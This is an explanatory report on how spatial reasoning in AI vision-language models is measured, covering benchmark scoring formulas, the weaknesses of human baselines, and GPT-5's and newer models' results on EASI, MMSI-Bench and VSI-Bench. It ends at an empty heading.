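# Spatial reasoning in general-purpose AI models: how it is measured and whether human-level scores carry over

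## What spatial reasoning is and how models are scored against people

Spatial reasoning is the ability to infer the positions, sizes, shapes, orientations and movements of objects and to draw conclusions from them. People use it when they pack a car boot, read a map or judge whether a wardrobe will go up the stairs. Robots, self-driving cars and augmented-reality devices also need some form of it. Since late 2024, researchers have built a series of tests to measure it in general-purpose AI models, which handle many kinds of task and include the models behind ChatGPT.

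Informed opinion on the answer is split. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Franzen, *Welcome to the AGI era*, VentureBeat, 2026). Three days later Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, wrote on X that spatial reasoning used to be one of the few things at which people were far ahead of computers, and that Astra had ended that lead. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported the remark in *OpenAI应用研究主管谈空间推理，称Astra已补上人类少数优势* (2026), along with an independent researcher's post from earlier the same day. The researcher wrote that Astra had solved every puzzle in their own spatial test, on which earlier language models had always gone wrong. IT之家 gave no human score for the test.

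Seven months earlier, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had included reasoning about physical space in a short list of seemingly simple tasks that leading systems still struggle with, along with counting the objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, so it is a fair record of what specialists believed at the time.

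Dates explain only part of the conflict. The benchmark chart in the Safety Report stops at November 2025, and Astra is a generation newer than the GPT-5 models OpenAI was selling then. But models from a single year have matched people on one spatial test and fallen far behind them on another. Checking a claim like Power's requires knowing which spatial task it refers to, how the answers were scored, and which people the models were compared with.

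### Six abilities

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and each spatial benchmark tends to have its own list of skills. In *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a group of models on eight such benchmarks and sorted the tasks into six abilities so they could describe them all in the same terms.

| Ability | What a task of this kind requires | Everyday example |
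|---|---|---|
| Metric measurement | Estimating a real length, distance or area from a picture | Judging from the photograph in a flat advert whether a two-metre sofa will fit along the wall |
| Spatial relations | Placing several objects relative to one another within one view | Telling someone that the keys are behind the lamp and left of the phone |
| Mental reconstruction | Working out the full three-dimensional shape of an object from one or a few views | Knowing from the front and side of a suitcase how it will look lying flat in the boot |
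| Perspective-taking | Working out what a scene looks like from a viewpoint other than the one shown | Telling a guest across the table that the salt is by her left hand |
| Deformation and assembly | Following an object through folding, bending, or the joining of its parts | Seeing which flap of a flattened cardboard box will end up as the lid |
| Comprehensive reasoning | Combining several of these over many steps, with memory | Finding the way back to a car in a multi-storey car park |

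The abilities overlap. Cai and colleagues treat spatial relations as building on metric measurement and mental reconstruction, and they note that perspective-taking can draw on both reconstruction and relations while adding a change of camera position. Mental reconstruction and perspective-taking both concern something out of sight, but reconstruction is about the detailed form of an object, while perspective-taking is about a whole scene and an observer who moves. A single photograph is enough to test perspective-taking, for example by asking "what would this room look like from the doorway?" Some questions also involve more than one ability. In their scheme, choosing which of four objects is nearest to a television counts as both measurement and relations, and counting the chairs in a filmed room counts as comprehensive reasoning, presumably because the count has to stay correct as the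 camera moves.

They distilled the six from existing AI benchmarks, not from experiments on people, but several match abilities psychologists had already distinguished. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of block figures and timed how long they took to decide whether both showed the same object. The time rose steadily with the angle between the two figures, as if people were turning one in their heads. Psychologists call this mental rotation, and it falls under mental reconstruction in the table.

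Other psychologists gave people large batteries of paper-and-pencil tests and looked for scores that rose and fell together. Wang, Tan and colleagues summarise that literature in *SITE*, a benchmark of 8,068 multiple-choice questions, and identify two factors as fundamental. Spatial visualisation is the ability to turn, fold or invert an object in the mind, regardless of one's own position. Spatial orientation, an older term for perspective-taking, is the ability to imagine how things look to an observer somewhere else. They also point out that psychology has never settled on one definition of spatial ability, and they used three classification systems together to build their test.

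One of those systems sorts tasks by the size of the space. A maze on paper or a folding puzzle is small relative to the body, a room is larger but still visible from one spot, and a person has to move through a neighbourhood to know it. Wang and colleagues cite work indicating that people's brains handle these scales by partly different mechanisms. This doesn't prove anything about AI models, but it is a reason not to assume that a model good at printed puzzles will also be good at finding its way round a building.

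Psychologists also distinguish two ways of describing where something is. A viewer-centred (egocentric) description places things relative to the observer, as in "the fridge is on my right". A map-like (allocentric) description places things relative to the surroundings, as in "the fridge stands against the north wall". If the speaker turns round, only the second description stays true. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced VSI-Bench, a benchmark of questions about filmed rooms, describes how people watching a space convert what they see from their own viewpoint into a map-like picture of the whole, a "cognitive map". With that map they can answer questions about positions they never occupied. Giving directions and planning a route both depend on this conversion.

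### How a picture reaches the model

Most tests in this field address vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. To turn an image into something the language model can process, software first cuts it into a grid of small squares called patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. An image of 448 by 448 pixels with 14-pixel patches gives 32 rows of 32, or 1,024 patches. A component called the vision encoder then turns the colour values of each patch into a long list of numbers, adds information about the patch's position in the grid, and blends in information from the other patches. The output is a series of image tokens, which the language model processes in a single sequence with the text tokens, the word fragments that make up the question. Many models also merge neighbouring patches, so that 1,024 patches become 256 tokens, which loses some fine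 detail.

Models usually receive video as a small number of still images. In the VSI-Bench experiments, Yang and colleagues gave most models 32 frames from each clip and gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, only 16.

Nothing in that sequence of tokens states how far away anything is. For a simple camera the relation between an object and its image is

h = f × H / Z

where H is the object's true height, Z its distance from the camera, f the focal length of the lens expressed in pixels, and h the height of the object in the image. Suppose f is 1,000. A chair one metre tall at a distance of two metres then covers 500 pixels, and a wardrobe two metres tall at four metres covers 500 pixels as well. Even someone who knows f exactly gets only the ratio of size to distance from the photograph. This is why Cai and colleagues describe metric measurement from flat images as inherently ambiguous without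 further information, and why they accept a fairly wide margin of error in the answers.

To convert the ratio to metres, a viewer needs a second view from a known position or an object of known size. Yang and colleagues' VSI-Bench paper gives the example of a drinks can, which people know is about 12 centimetres tall. If the can is 60 pixels tall in the image and a box next to it is 300, the box is about 60 centimetres tall. The same knowledge also allows a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without the skill the test is meant to measure. A model that has learned from text how long sofas usually are can estimate a sofa's length without looking at it, and the VSI-Bench models did beat chance on object sizes when they weren't shown the video.

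Hidden surfaces are another difficulty, because a photograph records only the nearest surface along each line of sight. It doesn't show the back of a sofa or the inside of a closed cupboard. In a picture of stacked cubes, some hidden cubes must be there because others rest on them, and people infer these almost without noticing. When Cai and colleagues showed such a picture to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the model identified the visible cubes but missed the hidden ones.

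### Scoring a choice among options

Many spatial benchmarks are multiple-choice, which makes marking easy and leaves a problem with guessing. On four-option questions a model that picks at random gets 25% right, on two-option questions 50%, so the same raw percentage can stand for very different amounts of skill. The problem was acute for SITE, where 62% of the questions have four options, about 20% have two, and the rest have three, five or six. Wang and colleagues therefore score it by chance-adjusted accuracy, which subtracts the number of answers that guessing would get right:

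chance-adjusted accuracy = (Σ Xᵢ − Σ 1/nᵢ) / (N − Σ 1/nᵢ)

Here N is the number of questions, Xᵢ is 1 if the answer to question i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and nᵢ is the number of options for question i. Random guessing scores 0, answering every question correctly scores 1 (or 100, since authors often multiply by 100), and a result worse than guessing is negative.

Suppose a test has ten questions, six with four options and four with two. Guessing should get 6 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/2 = 3.5 of them right. A model with seven correct answers scores (7 − 3.5) / (10 − 3.5), or 0.54. If all ten questions had four options, the same seven correct answers would score (7 − 2.5) / (10 − 2.5), or 0.60.

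When every question has the same number of options, the formula simplifies to (accuracy − r) / (1 − r), where r is the share that guessing gets right. For example, *MMSI-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 four-option questions, each of which requires combining at least two images. It reports that people answer 97.2% of them correctly, so their adjusted score is (97.2 − 25) / 75, or 96.3 out of 100.

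The correction barely changes scores near the top but lowers low scores substantially. It reduces GPT-5's 40.1% on the same questions to 20.1 and widens the gap between the model and people from 57 points to 76. In general, the adjustment divides every difference by 1 − r, so gaps grow by a third on four-option tests and double on two-option tests. Gaps in raw accuracy are therefore not comparable with gaps in chance-adjusted accuracy, and a figure like "76 points behind people" can't be interpreted without knowing which measure was used.

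The formula also assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer guesses at random among all the options. If common sense rules out one option in four, a model that knows nothing about the picture can guess among the other three, get 33.3% right and receive an adjusted score of 11. Designers can only deal with this by writing plausible wrong options or by checking how a model does without the image. When MMSI-Bench withheld the images from GPT-4o, the model's accuracy dropped close to random guessing, so common sense helps little on that test.

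### Scoring a number

"How long is this room?" has no list of options, and hardly anyone will hit the exact figure. For such questions the VSI-Bench paper introduced mean relative accuracy, which awards partial credit according to how close the estimate comes:

mean relative accuracy = (1/10) × Σ 𝟙( |ŷ − y| / y < 1 − θ ), for θ = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95

The true value is y and the estimate is ŷ. The fraction is the relative error, the size of the mistake as a share of the true value. The symbol 𝟙 is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. There are ten tolerance levels, from 50% down to 5% in steps of five points, and the score is the share of them that the estimate falls within.

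Suppose a room is 4.0 metres long and the model answers 3.3. The error is 0.7 metres, or 17.5% of the true length. That is within seven of the ten tolerances (50, 45, 40, 35, 30, 25 and 20%) but outside the other three (15, 10 and 5%), so the answer scores 0.7. An answer of 3.9 metres is off by 2.5%, which is within all ten tolerances, so it scores the full 1.0 without being exact. An answer of 2.9 metres scores 0.5, and any answer at or below 2.0 metres, or at or above 6.0, scores 0.

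Because questions scored by mean relative accuracy have no fixed set of options, the metric has no correction for guessing, and a model can score well by using the typical-size shortcut. If most chairs of a certain kind are 90 centimetres tall and the one in the film is 80, a model that always answers "90" is off by 12.5% and scores 0.8 without using the film. Yang and colleagues guard against this in VSI-Bench by also reporting the score from always giving the most frequent answer. The metric also does not show the direction of an error, which matters for tasks such as ordering furniture. A model that overestimates the size of every room by a fifth gets the same score as one that underestimates it by a fifth.

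### What a human baseline depends on

A human baseline is the score that a sample of people reached on the same test as the model. Claims that a model is "human-level" rely on such a baseline, and researchers have considerable freedom in how they collect it.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing models with a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The sample is meant to cover the range of human ability, including skills that people develop only in adulthood and at school. Participants would work under the same conditions as the model, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and access to outside tools.

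Spatial tests fall far short of that. The MMSI-Bench baseline is the average score of five people who had not helped write the questions, and the SITE baseline is the average of seven. Samples that small cannot show how spatial skill varies across a population, and the result depends heavily on who happened to be available. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites a review that found the same faults across AI evaluation: small or convenience samples, people and models answering different sets of questions, and no reported uncertainty. It attributes some of the contradictory news about AI and human ability to the choice of tasks and people.

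The number of questions matters as much as the number of people. Testing people is slow, so researchers often give them only a sample of the benchmark. For VSI-Bench, the sample was 400 of more than 5,000 questions, with 50 for each of eight tasks. With one answer to each of 50 questions, a group whose true accuracy is 95% will usually score between about 89% and 100% by chance, so a lead of two or three points on one task of that size means very little.

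The choice of questions can matter more than that. Wang and colleagues gave people 50 questions from each of SITE's six categories and tested GPT-4o on both that subset and the full benchmark. GPT-4o's overall chance-adjusted scores were similar, at 35.6 on the subset and 37.8 on the full benchmark. In the category on three-dimensional information, however, it scored 11.0 on the subset and 26.9 on the full set. People scored 54.7 on the subset, so they led by 44 points on identical questions, but comparing their score with GPT-4o's full-set score would put the lead at 28.

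The remaining choice is the conditions under which people take the test. The VSI-Bench evaluators had unlimited time, received the question together with the video, and could replay the video as often as they liked. Yang and colleagues defend this because a model can go back over the video while it produces an answer, and because these systems are meant to match or exceed people in practical use. Their reasoning is sensible, and it sets the baseline at what people can do when they work carefully and without time pressure. People who watched the video once and answered from memory would presumably have scored lower, and a model could then have reached human level sooner.

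How far human scores fall short of perfect varies greatly between tests. People score 97% on MMSI-Bench, partly by design. Six researchers in three-dimensional vision spent more than 300 hours writing the questions, under instructions to make them as hard as possible for AI models but unambiguous and answerable by people. Three other reviewers then removed any unclear questions. The models' failures on the test are real, but its questions were chosen to produce a large gap between models and people, so the size of that gap should not be taken as typical of spatial tasks.

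On SITE, by contrast, people score only 67.5 on a chance-adjusted scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to limited attention, since some questions require the viewer to count or follow many things through a long video. Others test skills that people don't use every day, such as working out the matrix that describes a camera's movement. People are weaker still at estimating in metres. On VSI-Bench they score 94 or more on counting objects and on multiple-choice tasks, but only 60.4 on the size of an object, 47.0 on the distance between two objects and 45.9 on the floor area of a room. Under the benchmark's rule for numerical answers, 45.9 is roughly the score someone would get if every estimate were off by about 30%.

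On those tasks, a model can outscore people without being especially accurate, and GPT-5 outscored them on both object size and room size. Cai and colleagues, who reported that result, urge caution about the model's strong results on measurement and spatial relations, partly because people score much lower on SITE than on the other benchmarks. People's estimates of floor area are off by nearly a third, so a model can match them with errors that large, whereas matching people on MMSI-Bench would require answering almost every question correctly.

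## GPT-5 on eight spatial benchmarks at once

Object size and room size are two small parts of a larger comparison called EASI. In 2025 Cai and colleagues, most of them researchers at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, ran GPT-5 and twelve other models on eight spatial benchmarks. The benchmarks contain about 24,000 questions on 31,000 images and 4,500 videos, and the runs used more than ten billion tokens. GPT-5 has had several successors, so its scores only show where things stood in late 2025, but the study remains useful because it tested so many spatial tasks with the same method.

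The eight benchmarks have different instructions and scoring methods. Some require the model to answer immediately with a letter, others require it to reason first, and STARE scores some of its tasks by a measure other than accuracy. Cai and colleagues replaced these with a single prompt, instructing the model to think step by step, rely on what the image shows, never refuse, and put its final letter between two markers. A program then extracted the letter, and answers without one counted as wrong. All scores in the overall comparison use chance-adjusted accuracy. The team also ran each benchmark with its original prompt, and GPT-5's overall scores changed by about two points at most.

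Cai and colleagues took EASI's human scores from the eight benchmarks' own papers and converted them to the adjusted scale, without testing any people themselves. The scores therefore have the same weaknesses as the original baselines, including the very small samples.

| Benchmark | What its questions involve | GPT-5 | People | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCognition | Basic concepts that children acquire, few of them spatial | 78.5 | 79.1 | 1 |
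| SITE | Counting, locating, relations and movement in photographs and video | 61.5 | 67.5 | 6 |
| SpatialViz | Rotating, folding and cutting objects in the mind | 34.8 | 76.6 | 42 |
| OmniSpatial | Motion, handling of objects, geometric puzzles, other viewpoints | 44.4 | 90.2 | 46 |
| MindCube | Piecing together a scene from a few views | 35.4 | 91.9 | 57 |
| VSI-Bench | Filmed rooms (multiple-choice questions only) | 36.3 | 95.1 | 59 |
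| STARE | Moving and turning shapes, cube nets, tangrams, viewpoints | 33.5 | 94.6 | 61 |
| MMSI-Bench | Combining two or more photographs | 20.1 | 96.3 | 76 |
| **Average** | | **43.1** | **86.4** | **43** |

GPT-5 had the highest average of any model, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 40.3, and it reached half the human average. It led on every benchmark except MindCube. But the average is a poor guide to scores on individual benchmarks. Without CoreCognition and SITE, GPT-5's average falls to 34 and the human average rises to 91.

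### What the two near-human scores contain

CoreCognition's tasks come from developmental psychology, the study of what children understand at different ages. One task is about whether an object still exists when it is out of sight, and another is about whether the amount of something stays the same when its shape changes. Cai and colleagues class only two of the twelve tasks as spatial reasoning. On the one about where things are, GPT-5 scored 63.2 and people scored 65.4. On the other, perspective-taking, GPT-5 scored 63.4 and people scored 86.6.

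GPT-5 made up the difference on tasks that have little to do with space, scoring 77.6 against 59.7 on hierarchical relations and 89.3 against 78.5 on the constancy of amounts. The one-point gap on CoreCognition is therefore a poor measure of spatial reasoning, and GPT-5 was 23 points behind on the part that involves another viewpoint.

SITE tests spatial reasoning throughout. Wang and colleagues assembled it by surveying existing datasets and then writing two new kinds of task, on taking another viewpoint and on moving scenes, to fill the gaps in them. GPT-5 scored within about ten points of people on five of the six categories and slightly higher than people on two of those five, spatial relations (74.1 against 73.0) and three-dimensional information (58.1 against 54.7). On the sixth, which requires relating several views of a scene, it scored 51.4 and people scored 87.5. Wang and colleagues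 had found the same weakness in earlier models, which trailed human experts most on perspective-taking.

GPT-5 looks close to human level on SITE because people score low on it. In the movement and navigation category, for example, people score 52.5 and GPT-5 scores 47.1, which is about five points below people but more than fifty below a perfect score. If people had done as well on SITE as they do on the six benchmarks below it in the table, GPT-5's 61.5 would be 29 points behind them instead of six.

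The two small leads are even weaker evidence, because people answered only a sample of the questions and GPT-5 answered all of them. That difference alone added 16 points to GPT-4o's score on three-dimensional information, where GPT-5 leads people by 3.4.

### Where the gap opens

The EASI paper breaks each benchmark down by task, which makes the split between near and far clearer. The table shows a selection of these results, with mean relative accuracy in the first two rows and chance-adjusted accuracy in the rest.

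| Task | Benchmark | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of an object in a filmed room | VSI-Bench | 73.7 | 60.4 |
| Distance between two objects in a filmed room | VSI-Bench | 33.6 | 47.0 |
| Relations between objects | SITE | 74.1 | 73.0 |
| Rotating a flat figure | SpatialViz | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| Rotating a three-dimensional figure | SpatialViz | −8.3 | 72.2 |
| Folding paper | SpatialViz | 43.3 | 91.7 |
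| Transforming a three-dimensional shape | STARE | 14.4 | 94.7 |
| Direction of an object as seen from another position | VSI-Bench | 14.3 | 93.7 |
| Placing one object relative to another across photographs | MMSI-Bench | 5.0 | 96.7 |

GPT-5 did well where it could rely on general knowledge or on what a single picture shows. Cai and colleagues attribute its strength on object sizes to having learned in training how big things usually are. In support of that explanation, GPT-5 did worse than people on distances in the same videos, where knowing the typical length of a sofa doesn't reveal how far it is from a door. Within a single view, the model can often read relations such as "left of" and "in front of" directly from the picture. Even so, Cai and colleagues found that it got the true relative sizes wrong in a crowded scene where perspective made near objects look large.

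The tasks GPT-5 is weak on require working out something that its pictures don't show. A flat figure stays fully visible as it rotates, but when a block figure rotates in three dimensions, some faces turn out of sight and others come into view, and one has to work out what the new ones look like. That may be why GPT-5 was within four points of people on flat rotation but 80 points behind on the three-dimensional version. Folding also changes which surfaces touch and which are visible.

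All three of MindCube's task types count as perspective-taking, but GPT-5's scores on them differed widely. It scored 89.5 on questions where the camera turns on the spot by a quarter or half turn, 56.4 where the camera moves around the objects, and 9.0 where it moves among them. Cai and colleagues point out that turning on the spot involves no imagined change of position, so the problem reduces to adding up a few fixed angles. A label such as "perspective-taking" can therefore cover both tasks that a model nearly always solves and tasks on which it does little better than guess.

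STARE gives some evidence about which step fails. Several of its tasks come in two versions, one with only the starting picture and one that adds pictures of the intermediate stages, such as a half-folded cube. With EASI's prompt, the extra pictures raised GPT-5's score from 30.6 to 46.7 on cube nets and from 44.4 to 73.7 on tangrams, puzzles in which flat pieces fit together into a shape. This suggests that keeping track of the intermediate stages was part of GPT-5's difficulty. But the pictures barely helped with three-dimensional transformations (14.4 to 18.6), and with STARE's own prompt they lowered GPT-5's scores on both flat and three-dimensional transformations.

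Cai and colleagues describe GPT-5's negative score on three-dimensional rotation as worse than random guessing, but the difference is small. The score corresponds to 15 correct answers out of 80, where guessing would average 20 and would get 15 or fewer about one time in eight. With SpatialViz's original prompt, GPT-5 got 24 right. Its adjusted score was also just below zero on two other tasks, rebuilding a cube in SpatialViz and judging an object's appearance in MMSI-Bench. GPT-5 was probably close to guessing on all three tasks, and nothing suggests that it was systematically choosing the wrong answer.

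### MMSI-Bench and its four kinds of failure

The largest gap was on MMSI-Bench. Its designers drew images from a pool of more than 120,000 and wrote three plausible wrong options and a step-by-step solution for each question.

Most of the questions are about the relative positions of cameras, objects and regions of a room, in every pairing. One might be about the direction of a window from a bed, and another about where the camera was for the second photograph. Others cover an object's measurements or appearance, the movement of the camera or an object, and problems that take several steps. GPT-5's best result was 48.6, on regions relative to the camera, where people score 93.7. It did worst on the appearance questions and on objects relative to other objects.

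The written solutions let the benchmark's designers compare a model's reasoning with a correct one and identify where it went wrong. They sorted the mistakes into four kinds:

- **Grounding errors.** The model misidentifies an object in a photograph or puts it in the wrong place, for instance by taking a cupboard for a fridge.
- **Overlap-matching and scene-reconstruction errors.** The model does not notice that the chair in one photograph is the chair in the other, and so fails to join the two into one room.
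- **Situation-transformation errors.** The model mixes up frames of reference, for example by giving the viewer's left when the question is about the left of someone facing the viewer.
- **Spatial-logic errors.** The model has the right facts about the scene and draws a wrong conclusion from them.

*Scaling Spatial Intelligence*, SenseTime's announcement of its own spatial model, includes a question about where a man with glasses in a single photograph stands from the point of view of the man beside him. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made a situation-transformation error, answering "right", which is how it looks to the viewer, instead of "left".

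Cai and colleagues saw something like the second and third kinds together in GPT-5's reasoning about two photographs with little overlap. The model sensibly looked for matching objects in the two pictures, but then got the camera's rotation wrong. They conclude more generally that GPT-5 often has a sound overall strategy but lacks the representation of space needed to make it work. They infer this from a handful of cases, and the reasoning text that a model displays is not a full record of how it reached its answer. The conclusion does fit the STARE result, where drawing the intermediate stages helped.

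Commercial models also had little advantage on MMSI-Bench. On tasks where models trailed people by more than 60 points, the best commercial model was typically no more than about 15 points ahead of the best freely available one.

### What the answer format does to a score

Nearly all of EASI is multiple choice. Chance-adjusted accuracy removes the average benefit of guessing, but asking each question several times with the options in a different order is a more direct check. A model that can solve the problem should choose the same answer wherever it appears in the list. Cai and colleagues ran this check on three benchmarks, counting a question as solved only if the model answered it correctly in every ordering.

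When a question counted as correct only if GPT-5 answered it correctly in every order of the options tested, its score dropped from 86.6% to 83.4% on CoreCognition and from 41.9% to 26.1% on MMSI-Bench. So reordering the options made it fail at least once on more than a third of the MMSI-Bench questions it had got right. Random guessing among four options would pass this check on one question in 256, so the 26% reflects some real ability. But the drop also means the ordinary 42% exaggerates that ability considerably, as the adjusted score of 20 already suggested.

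Another approach is to remove the answer options. *SpatiaLab* (2026) has multiple-choice and open-answer versions of its spatial questions. On the multiple-choice version, the best model got 54.9% and people got 87.6%. With open answers, the best model got 40.9% and people got 64.9%, so the top model score was 14 points lower and the human score 23 points lower.

Most of the model's drop could be the loss of lucky guesses. If each question has four options, adjusting for chance lowers 54.9% to 39.9%, almost exactly the best model's score with open answers. For people, the same adjustment lowers the score only from 87.6% to 83.5%, a small part of their drop. The rest presumably comes from how hard it is to word a spatial answer so that it matches the reference answer. Someone who writes "next to the lamp" when the reference answer is "behind the lamp" may have seen the scene perfectly well.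 The gap between model and people is thus 33 points with multiple choice and 24 with open answers, even though neither's ability to see the scene has changed.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (October 2026) has 522 tasks with free-form answers. People get 93.1% of them right and the best model gets 53.6%, a gap of almost 40 points. The benchmark also tests other skills, so spatial reasoning alone can't explain the gap. But the result shows that people can do very well without answer options when the tasks have clear answers, and that the smaller gap on SpatiaLab is not a general effect of open answers.

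A model's score also depends on how much it may write before answering. Cai and colleagues tested GPT-5's four levels of reasoning effort on 118 SpatialViz questions. Accuracy rose from 48.3% at the lowest level to 56.8% at the medium level, which they used for the main study. It fell to 52.5% at the highest level because 28 questions hit the time or length limit and were counted as wrong. GPT-5 got 68.9% of the other 90 right, though those were probably easier. These limits also distort comparisons between models. xAI's Grok 4 failed to finish more than 300 of the 1,180 SpatialViz questions, so its score of −6.6 reflects the length limit as much as its spatial ability.

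### Newer models on the same benchmarks

Since the EASI study, researchers have tested newer models on some of the same benchmarks, usually to compare them with their own methods. *ChainSpace*, a paper on training models for spatial tasks, includes overall scores for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. *SpatialCLI*, which is about teaching models to use spatial tools, includes scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro on two kinds of camera question from MMSI-Bench. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* focuses on three-dimensional rotation in SpatialViz and uses GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

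The table uses raw accuracy because the newer papers do, so its figures are higher than the adjusted scores above. The GPT-5 column comes from EASI's runs with each benchmark's original prompt.

| Test | GPT-5 | Newer model | People | Source for the newer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSI-Bench, all questions | 41.8 | 45.2 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 97.2 | *ChainSpace* (2026) |
| MMSI-Bench, one camera's position relative to another | 41.9 | 62.4 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 95.7 | *SpatialCLI* (2026) |
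| MMSI-Bench, movement of the camera | 28.3 | 59.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 98.6 | *SpatialCLI* |
| MindCube | 56.3 | 74.2 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 94.6 | *SpatialCLI* |
| SpatialViz, three-dimensional rotation | 30.0 | 50.0 (GPT-5.2) | 79.2 | *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) |
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 55.0 | 52.5 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 79.2 | *ChainSpace* |

Several gaps between the models and people shrank substantially. On three-dimensional rotation, the gap fell from 49 points to 29 within months, and GPT-5.2's score of 50% is well above chance, unlike GPT-5's. On MindCube, the gap fell from 38 points to about 20. The improvement of around 20 points on camera positions is also too large to be luck on 93 questions.

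Some of these gains look bigger than they are, because the prompts may differ. On the camera-movement questions, GPT-5 got 28.3% right with MMSI-Bench's own prompt and 41.9% with EASI's. Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement is 31 points over the first figure but 18 over the second. On MindCube, Gemini 3 Pro scores 70.8 in *ChainSpace* and 63.9 in *Spatial-TTT* (2026), a paper on models that keep learning while they watch a video. The questions should be the same, so differences of six or seven points between papers may mean nothing.

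Gemini 3 Pro barely improved on GPT-5 on MMSI-Bench as a whole, and its 45.2% appears to be the most recent overall score for a leading model without added tools. *S-Agent* (2026) breaks down Gemini 3 Pro's results by question type, with scores ranging from 37.6% on the position of objects relative to regions to 64.1% on measurement, while people score at least 94% on every type. Later models' results on the camera questions suggest that they would do better overall, but those questions make up a sixth of the benchmark, and GPT-5.6 Sol still got more than a third of the easier kind wrong.

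SpatialViz as a whole is harder to judge. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists people at about 82% and current models far below that, but it copies these figures from the benchmark's paper and updates them only when the paper changes. A program generates all the SpatialViz questions, so models are less likely to have seen them in training, as Epoch AI notes. The full benchmark would therefore be a good test for newer models.

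*SpaceMCP* (2026) improved the MMSI-Bench score of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small and cheap Google model, by giving it access to software that calculates distances, directions and camera movements from the images and returns them as numbers. The model reached 49.2%, more than Gemini 3 Pro scores alone. The software does much of the spatial work, so this score reflects the combination more than the model. Freely available models have also improved. The best of them scored about 30% on MMSI-Bench in 2025, and in *Parsing Visual Latents for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* (2026) the open model Qwen3.8-27B reaches 39.5% with the paper's method, about the same as GPT-5.

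SenseTime, which employs most of the EASI authors, has a stake in these rankings. In the announcement quoted earlier, it says its SenseNova-SI-1.3 has overtaken Gemini 3 Pro on the average of eight benchmarks on the EASI platform, but it gives no scores. The choice of benchmarks and the scoring are public, and GPT-5's lead over SenseTime's rivals in the 2025 study shows no sign of bias, but a ranking by a company that competes in it needs outside confirmation.

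*Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), a related test, has 500 questions about 20 recorded scenes. It takes its list of models to compare from MMSI-Bench, but not its questions. GPT-6 Astra, the model that led OpenAI's Boris Power to declare the human lead in spatial reasoning over, got 71.8% right, and GPT-5 got 65.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, got 74.2%, but its lead over Astra is only 12 questions, which could be due to chance.

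Astra scored above 90% on height, depth and relative position, where the older models were already close to that. Its main improvement over GPT-5 was on rotation, from 56.6% to 72.3%. It answered half of the questions about translation (movement from one place to another) correctly, and 27.4% of those about distance. Without a human score for the same questions, it isn't possible to tell from these figures whether Astra has caught up with people. They do show that in late 2026 a leading model could still get nearly all questions of one spatial kind right and most questions of another kind wrong, even about the same scenes.

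## VSI-Bench: questions about filmed rooms, and what can be answered without the film

GPT-5 had one of its clearest wins over people on VSI-Bench, in questions about the sizes of objects in filmed rooms. A group mostly at New York University released the benchmark in December 2024. Developers of spatial models have reported scores on it since, and those scores have risen a lot. In 2025, members of the same group found that a model can achieve much of this improvement without watching the film.

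### From room scans to questions

The 288 videos show real homes, offices, laboratories and factories. Yang and colleagues took them from three public collections, ScanNet, ScanNet++ and ARKitScenes, which pair each video with a 3D scan of the room and labels for the objects in it. A program uses the scan to count the objects of each type, record a box around each one and calculate the floor area. It then fills in templates to produce questions such as "How many chairs are in this room?" and takes the answers from its records.

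Each type of question has its own rule for working out the answer. An object's size is the longest side of its box, and the distance between two objects is the shortest gap between points scattered through their boxes. For order of appearance, the program records when each object first takes up enough pixels to count as visible. It also drops ambiguous questions, for example when two candidates for "closest to the sofa" are within 15 centimetres of each other (30 in large rooms). Only the route-planning questions were written by people, who described a walk between two objects and left the turns blank. Reviewers then answered the questions without knowing the official answers, and the team traced each error they flagged to the scan, the template or the rule.

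The overall score is the average over eight tasks. The human score of 79.2 combines weak estimates on the three measurement tasks (51 on average) with near-perfect answers on the other five (96). A model could therefore match people overall by scoring 75 on the measurement tasks and 82 on the other five, where it would be 14 points behind them.

### The maps that models draw

Yang and colleagues also tried to find out how models picture a room. They showed films to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in their tests, and told it to mark each object's position on a grid of ten squares by ten. They compared the distance between each pair of objects with the true distance on the grid, accepting an error of up to one square. The model got 64% of the distances right for objects one or two squares apart, 35% for those three to five squares apart, and none for those nine or more apart. Two freely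 available models showed the same decline.

*Thinking in Space* concludes that the model forms a series of local maps rather than a single map of the whole room. The measure exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a one-square margin is more generous for neighbouring objects than for objects at opposite ends of a room. People might also do badly on the distant pairs, and the paper only presumes that they would do better.

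In a related experiment, Gemini's accuracy at saying which object was closest to another rose from 46% to 56% when it drew a map first and used it to answer. With the correct map it got 66%, and with a correct map on a finer grid 78%. The figures seem to come from the 50-question subset, where ten points is five questions. Even with the finer map, the model got about one question in five wrong, so poor maps explain only some of its errors. Prompting it to reason step by step, which helps on many other kinds of problem, lowered its average on VSI-Bench by about four points.

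### Scores since 2024

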